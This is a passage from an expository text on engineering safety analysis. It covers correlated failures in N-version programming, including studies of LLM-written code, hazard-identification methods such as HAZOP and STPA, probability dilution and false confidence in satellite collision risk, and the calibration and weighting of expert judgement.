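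Knight and Leveson replied that this count did not test independence. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and a voting system's reliability depends on how often the programs fail together. They also pointed out that the critics' 64-page specification had dictated the algorithms and so left less room for diversity than Knight and Leveson's own. Their strongest evidence came from NASA, where a group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, examined 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports that work.

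The critics could still be right that a better process would reduce shared failures, but only a controlled comparison of processes could show this. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence did not hold for their particular problem.

AI systems have made such experiments much cheaper. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents and tested the 48 programs that passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Programs failed on an average of 387 inputs each, and voting in groups of three reduced the average to 131 per group. But one bad program accounted for more than half of the 387. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, so voting mostly removed the bad program's failures and left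 a mistake that many of the programs shared.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 percent when one model wrote all the programs. Changing the wording of the request made little difference.

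An engineer who relies on diversity therefore has to show how independent her versions are. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot show this for very low failure rates, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. Knight and Leveson suggest learning from hardware designers, who look for common causes of failure and change their designs to remove them instead of hoping that separate teams will differ.

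### Searching for what is missing

Engineers can also try to reduce the number of hazards they overlook. The chemical industry developed one method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in the 1960s. A team goes through a plant's drawings section by section, combining guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than" with quantities such as flow and temperature. For "reverse flow", the team asks whether liquid could run backwards through a pipe, what could cause that and what would happen next. In the plant with the new solvent, somebody considering "more temperature" might have asked whether the tank could get warm enough for the solvent to attack its seals, but nobody could have answered if no chemist had ever seen the reaction.

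Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands instead of pipes. Analysts draw a diagram of what controls what, and then ask of each command whether it could be dangerous in any of four ways:

- nobody gives it when it is needed
- somebody gives it when it is harmful
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or lasts too long.

Asking the last question about the factory press reveals a hazard. Suppose the stop command lasts only while something breaks the light beam. An operator who steps all the way past the beam no longer blocks it, so the ram starts again. An analyst who lists only broken parts would miss this hazard, because no part has failed.

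The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that cause harm without breaking, such as a camera that mistakes a white lorry for the sky. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not. Developers should redesign the car to handle the known hazardous scenarios, and use analysis and testing to find unknown hazardous ones. They cannot count the scenarios that remain unknown, so they have to argue that few are left, for instance because further testing rarely finds a new one.

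Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues analysed the same collision-avoidance system for cars with STPA and with an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which asks how each part could fail. Both methods found nearly all the types of hazard identified in the study, but STPA found more software errors and FMEA found more component failures, so it makes sense to use both. The comparison cannot show how many hazards both methods missed, because nobody had a complete list.

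Testing can also miss faults. Knight and Leveson cite Timothy Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suggest that people who write tests may overlook the same things as people who write programs.

### Near misses and surprises

Some hazards appear only in operation, often first as an event that does no harm. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut off emergency cooling water, but they found the open valve in time, and the reactor was running at low power. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there had not been warned about the Davis-Besse event. They made the same mistake, and the core partly melted.

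The NRC has run a programme since 1979 to look for accident precursors. Its analysts calculate the probability that each event would have led to core damage. If a pipe breaks and the only pump left fails once in 100 demands, the event has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming an accident. Analysts can learn from many such events without waiting for a meltdown. But they calculate the probability with a PRA model, so the result won't account for any mechanism missing from the model.

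Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of automated cars, proposes tracking how often surprises occur, including harmless ones. He warns that fixing each surprise may achieve very little. Suppose a car meets one every 10,000 miles, or about 100 in a million miles, and every kind of surprise is equally common. If there are only ten kinds, the developers will almost certainly see and fix all ten. If there are 10,000 kinds, nearly all of the 100 will be different, and fixing every one will reduce the rate by only 1 percent. The developers can tell which situation they are in by checking whether surprises repeat.

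A reasonable rule is to reopen a safety assessment when an event shows that a claim in the safety argument is false, whether or not anyone was hurt. If one claim is that a pump's estimated failure rate is 1 in 100 demands, a single failure does not meet this test, but ten failures in 100 demands do. Discovering an unlisted hazard always meets it if the argument includes the claim that the hazard list is complete.

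NASA's requirements for the Shuttle did not allow its fuel tank to shed dangerous debris, yet foam came off on many flights before Columbia was lost. Under this rule, NASA would have reconsidered its safety judgement the first time foam caused damage. Instead, each safe landing made the foam seem more like a maintenance problem.

### When safeguards cause accidents

Charles Perrow objects that every added safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. One of his examples is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, whose designers added metal plates at a late stage as a safety measure. In 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

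Knight and Leveson also note that redundancy can make a system less reliable because it adds parts that can fail. People may also change their behavior in response to a safeguard. Hansson cites evidence that drivers with better brakes drive faster or brake later. *Contributions to risk management* makes a similar point about offshore wells, where other parts of the system sometimes offset a new safety measure.

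Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, answered Perrow by studying organisations that run complicated and dangerous systems with very few serious accidents. On aircraft carriers they found constant training, people who checked one another's work, and junior sailors with the authority to stop a landing. They concluded that good organisation can keep such systems safe.

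In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views with the history of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow. In 1968, for example, the US Air Force kept a bomber circling near a radar station in Greenland so its crew could report whether a loss of contact with the station meant an attack. The bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles away with nuclear weapons on board. If it had hit the station, it might have caused the kind of false alarm it was there to prevent.

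The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so their work does not show how many others did the same things and still had accidents. Carrier crews also repeat the same operations thousands of times, which people working with a new technology cannot do. The researchers' reply to Perrow's objection is therefore stronger for familiar systems than for new ones, which most need protection against unlisted hazards.

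An engineer can act on the objection without giving up safeguards, by treating each one as a possible source of harm. A HAZOP team at the Fermi reactor could have asked what would happen if a plate came loose. She can also follow Hansson's advice to remove a hazard before trying to control it, for instance by using fireproof materials instead of keeping flammable ones cool. This usually leaves fewer parts to interact, but the new material may have hazards of its own, as did the asbestos that builders used for decades because it does not burn.

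## False confidence produced by correct calculation

The analysts in earlier examples understated risks because they overlooked a hazard, relied on a false assumption or made an arithmetic error. But a calculation can make a danger look small even when the model is right and every step is correct. Analysts who work out whether two orbiting objects will collide have this problem.

### The chance of a collision

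*Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) says that analysts in the early days of space tracking knew only how far apart two objects would probably be at their closest approach. They could not judge the danger from that alone, because a predicted distance of 100 metres is safe if the prediction is accurate to 20 metres, but not if it could easily be wrong by 100. Engineers on the Space Shuttle programme therefore developed a collision probability that allows for tracking errors. NASA's analysts now treat a probability above 1 in 10,000 as grounds for moving a satellite.

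The objects usually pass so quickly that analysts can treat their paths as straight lines and work in two dimensions, on a plane at right angles to the relative motion. One object sits at the centre of this plane and the other crosses the plane at some point. They collide if that point is within a distance R of the centre, where R is the sum of their radii. Analysts estimate the point from tracking data. If the error in each direction follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, they centre the same distribution on the estimate, and the collision probability is the share of it that falls within the circle of radius R around the first object.

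With R = 10 metres, the results are roughly as follows:

| Tracking error s | Collision probability if the estimated distance is 100 m | Collision probability if the estimated distance is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 9 |
| 70 m | 1 in 270 | 1 in 100 |
| 200 m | 1 in 900 | 1 in 800 |
| 1,000 m | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

In the middle column, the probability first rises as the tracking gets worse, because an object that seemed to be 100 metres away might be closer. It then falls, although the analyst knows even less, because the possible positions are spread so widely that hardly any of the distribution lies within a circle 20 metres across. Engineers call this probability dilution.

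The right-hand column shows the most alarming estimate possible, a direct hit. The collision probability is then

1 − exp(−R²/2s²),

and no other estimate with the same tracking error can give a higher one. For s = 1,000 metres, this maximum is

1 − exp(−100/2,000,000) ≈ 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

An alarm set at 1 in 10,000 therefore cannot sound, even if the objects are on a collision course and the estimate is exactly right. The same is true whenever s is more than about 707 metres.

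Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) point out in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that if the tracking error is ten times the combined radius, the analyst will always calculate at least a 99.5 percent probability of a miss. They say that errors of hundreds of metres are usual and can grow to kilometres for predictions more than a week ahead.

A falling collision probability would be reasonable if s described real movement. Balch and colleagues imagine two satellites that are certain to collide unless an operator fires a badly controlled thruster on one of them, which will push it in a random direction. This uncertainty is aleatory, and the more the push varies, the more likely the satellites are to miss each other. Tracking error is epistemic, so repeating the tracking with a worse radar does not change either satellite's path.

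### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues call this problem false confidence. A method has it if it would give a high probability to a particular false claim in most repetitions of the data collection. Because false confidence is a property of the method, even an analyst with no tendency to overconfidence would get the same result.

They prove that the problem is general. Let θ be the true value of some continuous quantity, X the data, and Bel(A) the probability that the method gives to a claim A after the analyst has seen the data. Then for any θ, and any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a false claim A such that

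P(Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ p.

For example, with α = 0.01 and p = 0.95, some false claim will receive a probability of at least 99 percent in at least 95 percent of repetitions. The theorem applies to any method, Bayesian or not, that spreads probability over the possible values without infinitely high peaks, however much data the analyst has.

The proof is short:

1. Draw a small region B around the true value.
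2. The probability of B cannot exceed the highest density of probability anywhere, multiplied by the size of B. Shrink B until this product is at most α in at least a proportion p of repetitions.
3. Let A be the claim that the true value lies outside B. This claim is false.
4. The probabilities of A and B add up to 1, so A receives at least 1 − α whenever B receives at most α.

For the satellites, the highest probability density is 1/(2πs²), and a circle of radius 10 metres has an area of 100π square metres. When s is 1,000 metres, the probability assigned to the circle is therefore at most 100π/(2,000,000π) = 0.00005. If the satellites are heading for a direct hit, B is the collision circle and A is the claim that they will miss.

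In most problems, a claim built this way is harmless. If a rod is exactly 10 centimetres long, a method will give a very high probability to the false claim that its length differs from 10 centimetres by more than a billionth of a millimetre, but nobody would base a decision on that claim. The theorem shows only that such claims exist. It does not show that most probabilities are misleading or that Bayesian arithmetic contains an error, and it does not identify which claims to distrust, because B depends on the unknown true value.

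Balch and colleagues conclude that Bayesians are wrong to give probabilities to fixed but unknown facts. The theorem alone supports this only weakly, because even a claim as trivial as the one about the rod satisfies it. The satellite example is more persuasive because the false claim in it is the one that matters. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts have to check in each case whether the affected claims are of practical interest.

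Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, argues that people who write statistical software cannot make this check because they do not know what its users will ask. He also gives a less trivial example, in which a statistician takes ten readings of a quantity with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 and wants to know the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, which is 10. In 1,000 simulated sets of readings, a Bayesian analysis often assigned a probability close to 1 to the false claim that the ratio was 9 or less, even though it used a prior designed for estimating this ratio.

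Balch and colleagues expect the worst cases of false confidence where the danger lies in a closed region, as it does for a collision. By contrast, a tank might be unsafe at any pressure above 80 bar, a range with no upper limit. If its gauge reads 70 bar, the calculated probability of an unsafe pressure rises towards 50 percent as the gauge's error grows.

### A limit on belief in false claims

The statisticians Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu proposed a criterion that rules out false confidence. For every false claim A and every α between 0 and 1, it requires that

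P(Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≤ α.

A false claim may therefore receive a belief of 95 percent or more in at most 5 percent of repetitions, and a belief of 99 percent or more in at most 1 percent.

Ordinary probabilities cannot meet this criterion for every claim because they have to add up to 1. An analyst with poor data has little reason to believe that a collision will happen, but any probability she withholds from "collision" goes to "miss". To avoid this, she needs a non-additive measure of belief, which lets her give little belief to both a claim and its opposite. Balch and colleagues pair belief with plausibility, which is 1 minus the belief in the opposite claim. If she has no evidence either way, a collision has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

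A confidence region is a simple way to do this. For the satellites, the analyst draws a circle around the estimated point with a radius of about 2.45 times s, which is large enough that circles drawn this way contain the true point 95 percent of the time. She then gives 95 percent belief to any claim that is true everywhere in her circle, and none to other claims.

Suppose the estimated distance is 100 metres. If s is 20 metres, her circle has a radius of 49 metres and lies well outside the 10-metre collision circle, so she has 95 percent belief in a miss. If s is 1,000 metres, her circle has a radius of about 2,450 metres and contains the whole collision circle along with many points where the objects would miss, so she has no belief in either outcome and both are fully plausible.

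This meets the criterion because, if the objects are going to collide, she can believe in a miss only when her circle fails to contain the true point, which happens 5 percent of the time.

Non-additive belief is not sufficient. Balch and colleagues note that a measure could depart very slightly from additivity and still have nearly all of the original problem. Even a method that meets the criterion may not be useful, because the criterion limits belief in false claims without requiring any belief in true ones. An analyst who never believed anything would meet it.

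### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can argue that a probability of 1 in 20,000 is correct, because collisions are rare and a vague estimate is poor evidence that one is coming. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman compare this to two cars in a large car park. If we know only that both cars are somewhere in it, they are probably not next to each other.

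The reply is stronger than it may seem. Suppose that objects do cross the plane equally often at every point, and that a million encounters have an estimated distance of zero with a tracking error of 1,000 metres. About 50 of them, or 1 in 20,000, will end in a collision, and the alarm will miss all 50. But preventing them would take a million manoeuvres, or 20,000 for each collision avoided. An operator who sets the threshold at 1 in 10,000 is willing to make no more than 10,000 for each, so by that standard the operator is right not to move.

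However, this depends on the assumption that every crossing point is equally common. Tracking errors describe how estimates scatter around the true point, but the analyst has one estimate and wants to know where the true point may be. Morris, Hejduk and Newman explain in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that the standard formula relies on a flat prior to make this inference, which means treating every point as equally likely before any tracking. They consider this reasonable for someone with no reason to favour any point. But lacking such a reason does not mean that every point occurs equally often, so the result may not match the long-run frequency of collisions.

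Martin makes a similar distinction between Bayesians who would bet on their prior and those who use a flat one for convenience. If the prior accurately describes how often things happen, a claim's probability after the data will exceed ten times its prior probability in at most one data set in ten. This protects someone with real prior knowledge from being misled by freak data. But a flat prior makes a collision improbable only because the collision circle is small compared with the plane, and poor tracking data cannot raise the probability by much.

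If this made the probabilities too low, their total over several years should fall below an independent estimate. Morris and colleagues compared the totals for two satellites from 2021 to 2024 with estimates from a NASA model of debris density. The total was about the same as the model's estimate for one satellite and much higher for the other. The debris model may be wrong, but the comparison does not show that the standard formula generally understates how often collisions happen. Morris and colleagues also tried to replace the flat prior with one based on the Hubble Space Telescope's records, but it fitted so badly that they suspected they had made a mistake.

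Even when the low probability is accurate, it is a poor reason to stop tracking the objects. Hejduk and colleagues say that the probability in such cases is low because analysts know so little about where the objects are. More tracking could show whether the risk is high or negligible. In the first table, reducing the error from 1,000 metres to 20 metres changes the probability from 1 in 20,000 to either 1 in 9 or less than 1 in a million, depending on the new estimate.

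### A calibrated distribution for the distance

In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) keep a distribution that adds up to 1 but construct it differently. The standard method spreads probability over the plane and then calculates the distance from the centre. Cunen and colleagues calculate how often each possible true distance would produce an estimate at least as large as the one observed. They calibrate the resulting confidence distribution so that, for example, the true distance falls in its lowest tenth in one-tenth of repetitions.

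They test both methods on satellites that only just collide, with a combined radius of 2 and a true distance of 1.99. As the tracking gets worse, the standard method increasingly often assigns a miss a probability above 95 percent. The confidence distribution does so in only about 5 percent of simulations, however poor the tracking is. In one example with an estimated distance of 5 and a tracking error of 2.5, the standard method gives a collision just under 5 percent, while the confidence distribution gives it 22 percent.

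A confidence distribution for distance solves the problem for the question that satellite operators ask, but the false confidence theorem still applies. The distribution is additive, so it still gives high confidence to the false claim that the distance is not within a tiny interval around its true value. Cunen and colleagues twice say without qualification that their method is free of false confidence, but their more careful statement is that this holds "at least with respect to all interval statements". Analysts also need to construct a separate distribution for each quantity, because they cannot derive the one for distance from those for the two coordinates.

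The confidence in a collision is also easy to misread. With R = 10 metres, a tracking error of 1,000 metres and an estimated distance of 500 metres, it is about 88 percent. This figure is a p-value. If a collision were coming, the estimated distance would be 500 metres or more about 88 percent of the time, so the estimate is no evidence against a collision. It does not mean that 88 percent of such encounters end in a collision.

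In *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulini and colleagues prove that a similar p-value is never smaller than the standard collision probability. They applied both to a large NASA set of real encounters, with each alarm threshold set at 1 in 10,000. The p-value flagged 11,576 encounters and the collision probability flagged 315. None of the encounters ended in a collision, so the comparison cannot show how many collisions either alarm would have missed.

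### How NASA's analysts respond

NASA's conjunction analysts know about probability dilution. Hejduk and colleagues classify an encounter with a low collision probability and poor tracking as "No Conclusion" instead of "Safe", but do not require a manoeuvre. They presume that the objects will miss unless there is good evidence of danger. A manoeuvre has its own risks, such as a stuck thruster, and it interrupts the satellite's work.

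Balch and colleagues propose the opposite presumption, under which an operator would draw a confidence region around each object and act whenever the two regions came close enough for a collision. They calculate that regions of four standard deviations would limit the chance of an unflagged collision to 0.23 percent. The operator could respond to a flag by gathering more data, and would have to manoeuvre only if the regions still overlapped at the last moment.

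The main objection is the number of manoeuvres. Hejduk and colleagues tried three rules on records from 12 NASA spacecraft in 2017 and 2018, using the information available one day before each closest approach:

| Rule for acting | Encounters that required action |
|---|---|
| The collision probability is above 1 in 10,000 | 33 |
| The highest probability that any size of tracking error would give is above 1 in 10,000 | 75 |
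| A 95 percent confidence region touches the collision circle | 335 |

In later data, Hejduk and Snow found that using confidence regions of three standard deviations would require about 75 to 90 actions a year per spacecraft at altitudes of 600 to 800 kilometres, compared with one or two under the present rule. They say most operators could not or would not accept this. The rule in the middle row seems a better compromise. In 2024 they thought operators could probably absorb its extra work, although Hejduk and colleagues had earlier worried that new radars would add too many encounters.

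NASA's analysts also argue that it is inconsistent to demand large manoeuvres whenever the data on a tracked object are poor, because operators already accept the risk from debris too small to track. Hejduk and Snow cite a model in which such debris makes up about 92 percent of the objects in low orbit that could disable a satellite. This is a fair argument against devoting large resources to a small part of the total risk. But operators accept the risk from untracked debris because they cannot avoid it, whereas they can often gather more data about a tracked object.

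### Would the alarm have sounded?

An operator who is told that an encounter is safe can ask how likely the method would have been to raise an alarm if the objects had been on a collision course. If it would not have raised one, the absence of an alarm is no evidence of safety. Martin quotes the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that a procedure provides evidence that an error is absent only if it would very probably have signalled the error had it been present.

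For satellites, the answer takes a few lines of algebra. When s is much larger than R, an estimated distance d gives a collision probability of about

(R²/2s²) × exp(−d²/2s²).

The alarm sounds if this is above the threshold T, which means that exp(−d²/2s²) has to be above 2Ts²/R². If a direct hit is coming, exp(−d²/2s²) is also the chance that tracking errors will produce an estimate larger than d. The chance that the alarm stays silent is therefore 2Ts²/R², and the chance that it sounds is

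1 − 2Ts²/R²,

or zero if this is negative. With R = 10 metres and T = 1 in 10,000, the alarm would catch 98 percent of direct hits when s is 100 metres, 50 percent when s is 500 metres, and none when s is 1,000 metres. To catch 98 percent at 1,000 metres, the operator would have to lower the threshold to one in a million. Balch and colleagues conclude that no single threshold can detect collisions equally reliably in all encounters.

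Morris and colleagues averaged this chance over the real encounters of three missions, with one day's notice. The average was 71 percent for the Terra satellite, 70 percent for NOAA 20 and 39 percent for the Fermi space telescope. When they added up Terra's collision probabilities with and without manoeuvres, the manoeuvres seemed to remove 91 percent of the risk.

The operator also has to count false alarms, because an alarm that always sounds would catch every collision. Morris and colleagues consider an alarm based on a p-value that would catch 99.99 percent of direct hits at any level of tracking error, but a preliminary NASA analysis suggested that it would require about eight times as many manoeuvres as the present rule.

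The test also does not replace an estimate of how common the danger is. Hejduk and Snow show how to combine the two. If a satellite has a 4 in 10,000 chance of being hit by a trackable object during its life, and the alarm catches 90 percent of coming collisions, the remaining risk is

(1 − 0.9) × 0.0004 = 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000,

provided that every manoeuvre works. The detection rate also depends on knowing the tracking errors. If they are larger than the analyst thinks, the alarm will miss more collisions than the formula predicts.

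Analysts in other fields can apply the same test by assuming that the danger is real, simulating the resulting data, and counting how often their method raises an alarm. Suppose that a turbine running at 50 cycles a second will shake itself apart if its natural frequency is within half a cycle of that speed. An engineer measures the natural frequency with an instrument whose standard error is 20 cycles, uses a flat prior, and reports a 98 percent probability that the turbine is safe. Her arithmetic is correct, but she would have reported at least 98 percent whatever the instrument showed, because even a reading of exactly 50 would have given only a 2 percent probability of danger.

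## Calibration and other checks on risk judgements

Engineers can test an alarm by simulating the danger and counting how often the alarm sounds. They can't test an expert's judgement this way, but they can compare the expert's past judgements with what happened. This comparison works well for common events but hardly at all for rare accidents, so judgements about rare accidents need less direct checks.

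### A table of forecasts

Suppose that Ruth inspects 100 pumps and gives each one a probability of needing repair within a year. A year later, she compares her forecasts with the repair log:

| Ruth's probability | Pumps | Pumps that needed repair | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

Ruth is calibrated, because repairs happened as often as she said they would. (A real table would rarely match so exactly, since even a perfect forecaster's results vary by chance.)

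Omar does not inspect any pumps. He knows that 30 percent of such pumps need repair each year, so he gives every pump a 30 percent probability. Thirty of the 100 pumps did need repair, so he is calibrated too. But his forecasts do not help an owner decide which pumps to repair first.

A measure proposed by the meteorologist Glenn Brier separates the two forecasters. For each forecast, take the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a repair as 1 and no repair as 0, and square it. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so a lower score is better. Of the pumps that Ruth put at 10 percent, five contribute (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 each and 45 contribute 0.01 each, which makes 4.5. The other two groups add 6.3 and 3.2, so her score is

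(4.5 + 6.3 + 3.2) / 100 = 0.14.

Omar's score is 0.21. Both scores follow from a formula with three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error.

The uncertainty depends only on how common repairs are, and is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 here. Discrimination measures how much the repair rates in a forecaster's groups differ from the overall rate. It is 0.07 for Ruth and zero for Omar, who has only one group. Neither has any calibration error.

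Lena sorts the pumps exactly as Ruth does, but she says 0 percent where Ruth says 10, and 100 percent where Ruth says 80. This overconfidence adds a calibration error of 0.013, which brings her score to 0.153. She still does better than Omar, so poor calibration does not make a forecaster useless. But five of the pumps she called certain to last needed repair, and an owner who believed her would have had no spare parts for them.

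### Calibrated beliefs and knowledge

A single forecast cannot show whether the forecaster is calibrated. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70 percent and then loses. He may have judged badly or been unlucky. To find out, one would have to look at many battles that generals gave a 70 percent chance of winning and see whether they won about 70 percent of them.

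Calibration is a property of a series of beliefs, so it does not turn any one of them into knowledge. If, for each of 50 pumps, Ruth is 90 percent sure that it will last the year, and she is calibrated, about five of those beliefs are false. The other 45 or so are true, but she had the same grounds for all 50.

Even her probabilities may be wrong for every pump. Suppose that ten of the 50 pumps carry seawater and that all five repairs were to those ten. The repair rate was then 50 percent for the seawater pumps and zero for the rest, so 10 percent was too low for the first group and too high for the second, and the errors cancelled out in the table. Good calibration is therefore evidence that a forecaster's probabilities are right on average, but a reviewer still has to ask what supports the probability for a particular pump.

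### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for three different errors, which Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, illustrate with a ten-question quiz:

- Overestimation is thinking too highly of one's own performance. A student believes he got five answers right when he got three.
- Overplacement is ranking oneself too high among others. A student thinks she came top when half the class beat her.
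- Overprecision is being too sure that one's belief is accurate. If 100 students are each at least 90 percent sure that they scored below 5, and 20 of them scored above 5, they are overprecise.

People often overestimate their own performance and, at the same time, rank themselves too low. Moore and Healy explain that people know little about their own results and much less about everyone else's. Suppose students expect to score 5 on a quiz, but it is hard and they all score 2. A student who senses she did badly might reasonably guess 3 for herself. She has less reason to change her expectation for the others, so she guesses 4 for them. She overestimates her score but wrongly believes she did worse than the others. If the quiz is easy and everyone scores 8, the same reasoning leads her to guess 7 for herself and 6 for the others, so she underestimates her score but wrongly believes she did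 better than them.

Of the three kinds of overconfidence, overprecision matters most for a risk estimate and is the most persistent. According to Moore and Healy, changing how a question is asked alters the amount of overprecision but does not make people give ranges that are too wide. An engineer who admits that other firms have better analysts may still be far too sure of her own numbers.

### Intervals that are too narrow

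In the usual experiment on overprecision, people answer a question such as "How long is the Nile?" with a range they are 90 percent sure contains the true value. These ranges contain the true value less than half the time. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, who documented this, begged their subjects to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", that is, to make their ranges wider.

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, found that people were overconfident even though they knew they lacked knowledge, because they did not know how to allow for it. Participants estimated quantities that vary, such as the commuting times of workers in Philadelphia, by giving a probability to each of several ranges, such as 20 to 30 minutes. Their probabilities were spread about as widely as the real commuting times. They should have been spread more widely, because participants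 were also unsure what a typical commute was.

An engineer can make the same mistake when predicting how long a filter will last. Suppose that the lives of individual filters vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10 days, and that her estimates of the average are typically wrong by a similar amount. If she allows for the variation between filters (aleatory uncertainty) but not for the error in her estimates (epistemic uncertainty), her 90 percent ranges will extend about 16 days either side of her estimate and contain the true life only about 75 percent of the time. Calibrated ranges would extend about 23 days either side.

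Professionals make similar errors. Friedman collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries. When they said a statement had a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 58 percent of the time. Ninety-six percent of them would have done better if they had made every judgement with less certainty. Two minutes of training reduced the overconfidence significantly.

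These were quick answers to a survey, and official assessments can be different. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were underconfident. Widening every expert's ranges by a standard amount would therefore be a mistake. An organisation needs records of its own forecasts, but Friedman says American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting them because the results might expose analysts to too much criticism.

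### The constants of physics

Physicists have long published error ranges for the speed of light and other constants, and later measurements show how good those ranges were. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) made this comparison in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* and found that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors. A 98 percent range should miss the true value 2 percent of the time, but 7 percent of 306 estimates of particle properties were outside that range. In seven other sets of measurements, between 7 and 57 percent were outside it, with a median of 14 percent.

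These physicists were reporting measurements, not guessing at facts such as the length of the Nile. A likely reason for their errors is that repeating a measurement shows how much the readings scatter, but not whether the instrument is off by the same amount every time, so physicists have to judge the size of such systematic errors. The statistician W. J. Youden noted in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by many times the error that either had stated.

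Large errors in scientific measurements are also more common than the usual bell curve implies, as *Not Normal* (2016) found. Shlyakhter (1994) proposed using the record of past errors to widen the ranges in probabilistic risk assessments. He described the chance of a large error with an exponential curve fitted to errors in physical measurements, population projections and energy forecasts. If the chance of an error larger than x reported standard deviations is e⁻ˣ, errors of more than three standard deviations happen 5 percent of the time, instead of the 0.3 percent that a bell curve gives. This correction has some evidence behind it, but an analyst who uses it must assume that errors in estimating reactor risks resemble past errors in measuring electrons or projecting populations.

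### Cooke's classical model

If experts differ in how well calibrated they are, it seems sensible to give more weight to the better ones. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this, called the classical model, which analysts have used for nuclear safety, food poisoning and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. It works as follows:

1. The analyst prepares a set of seed questions, often about ten. They come from the experts' own field, and the experts do not know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will.
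2. For each seed question and each real question, every expert gives three values. The expert should think that the true value has a 5 percent chance of being below the first, a 50 percent chance of being below the second and a 95 percent chance of being below the third.
3. The analyst calculates a calibration score from the seed questions. It is the probability that a calibrated expert would, by chance, have results that fit the stated percentages at least as badly as this expert's do.
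4. The analyst calculates an information score, which is higher if the expert's probabilities are more concentrated. Doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the width of the expert's 90 percent ranges.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight, and the others get weights in proportion to their products. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined experts the best score on the seed questions.
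6. For each real question, the analyst takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

The calibration score falls quickly when ranges are too narrow. If seven out of ten answers are outside an expert's 90 percent ranges, the chance of a calibrated expert doing so badly is about 1 in 110,000. (The full score also counts how many answers fall above and below the middle value.)

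Here are three invented experts, with a cutoff of 0.05:

| Expert | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 2/3 |
| Bill | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 1/3 |
| Cora | 0.0001 | 4.0 | 0.0004 | 0 |

Cora gives the most precise answers, but the truth is outside her ranges so often that the analyst ignores them. The analyst gives Bill's answers some weight because his ranges are narrower than Ada's and not too badly calibrated.

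The last step averages the experts' probabilities rather than the ends of their ranges. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example in which one expert's 90 percent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which is just as narrow as the originals but very unlikely according to both experts. Averaging the probabilities gives a range from 0 to 11.

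Averaging also matters if the analyst wants only a single best estimate. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' middle values averaged 533, but the middle values of the combined distributions were close to 200.

### The record against equal weighting

The simplest alternative is to give every expert the same weight. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than one-third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate, and that performance weighting scored better than equal weighting in all but one of those studies. But this comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the results, which favours performance weighting.

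A fairer test is to set the weights with some of the seed questions and score them on the rest. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) set the weights with 80 percent of the questions and repeated the test for every possible split. A study with ten seed questions has 45 such splits. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weighting did better in 42 of them.

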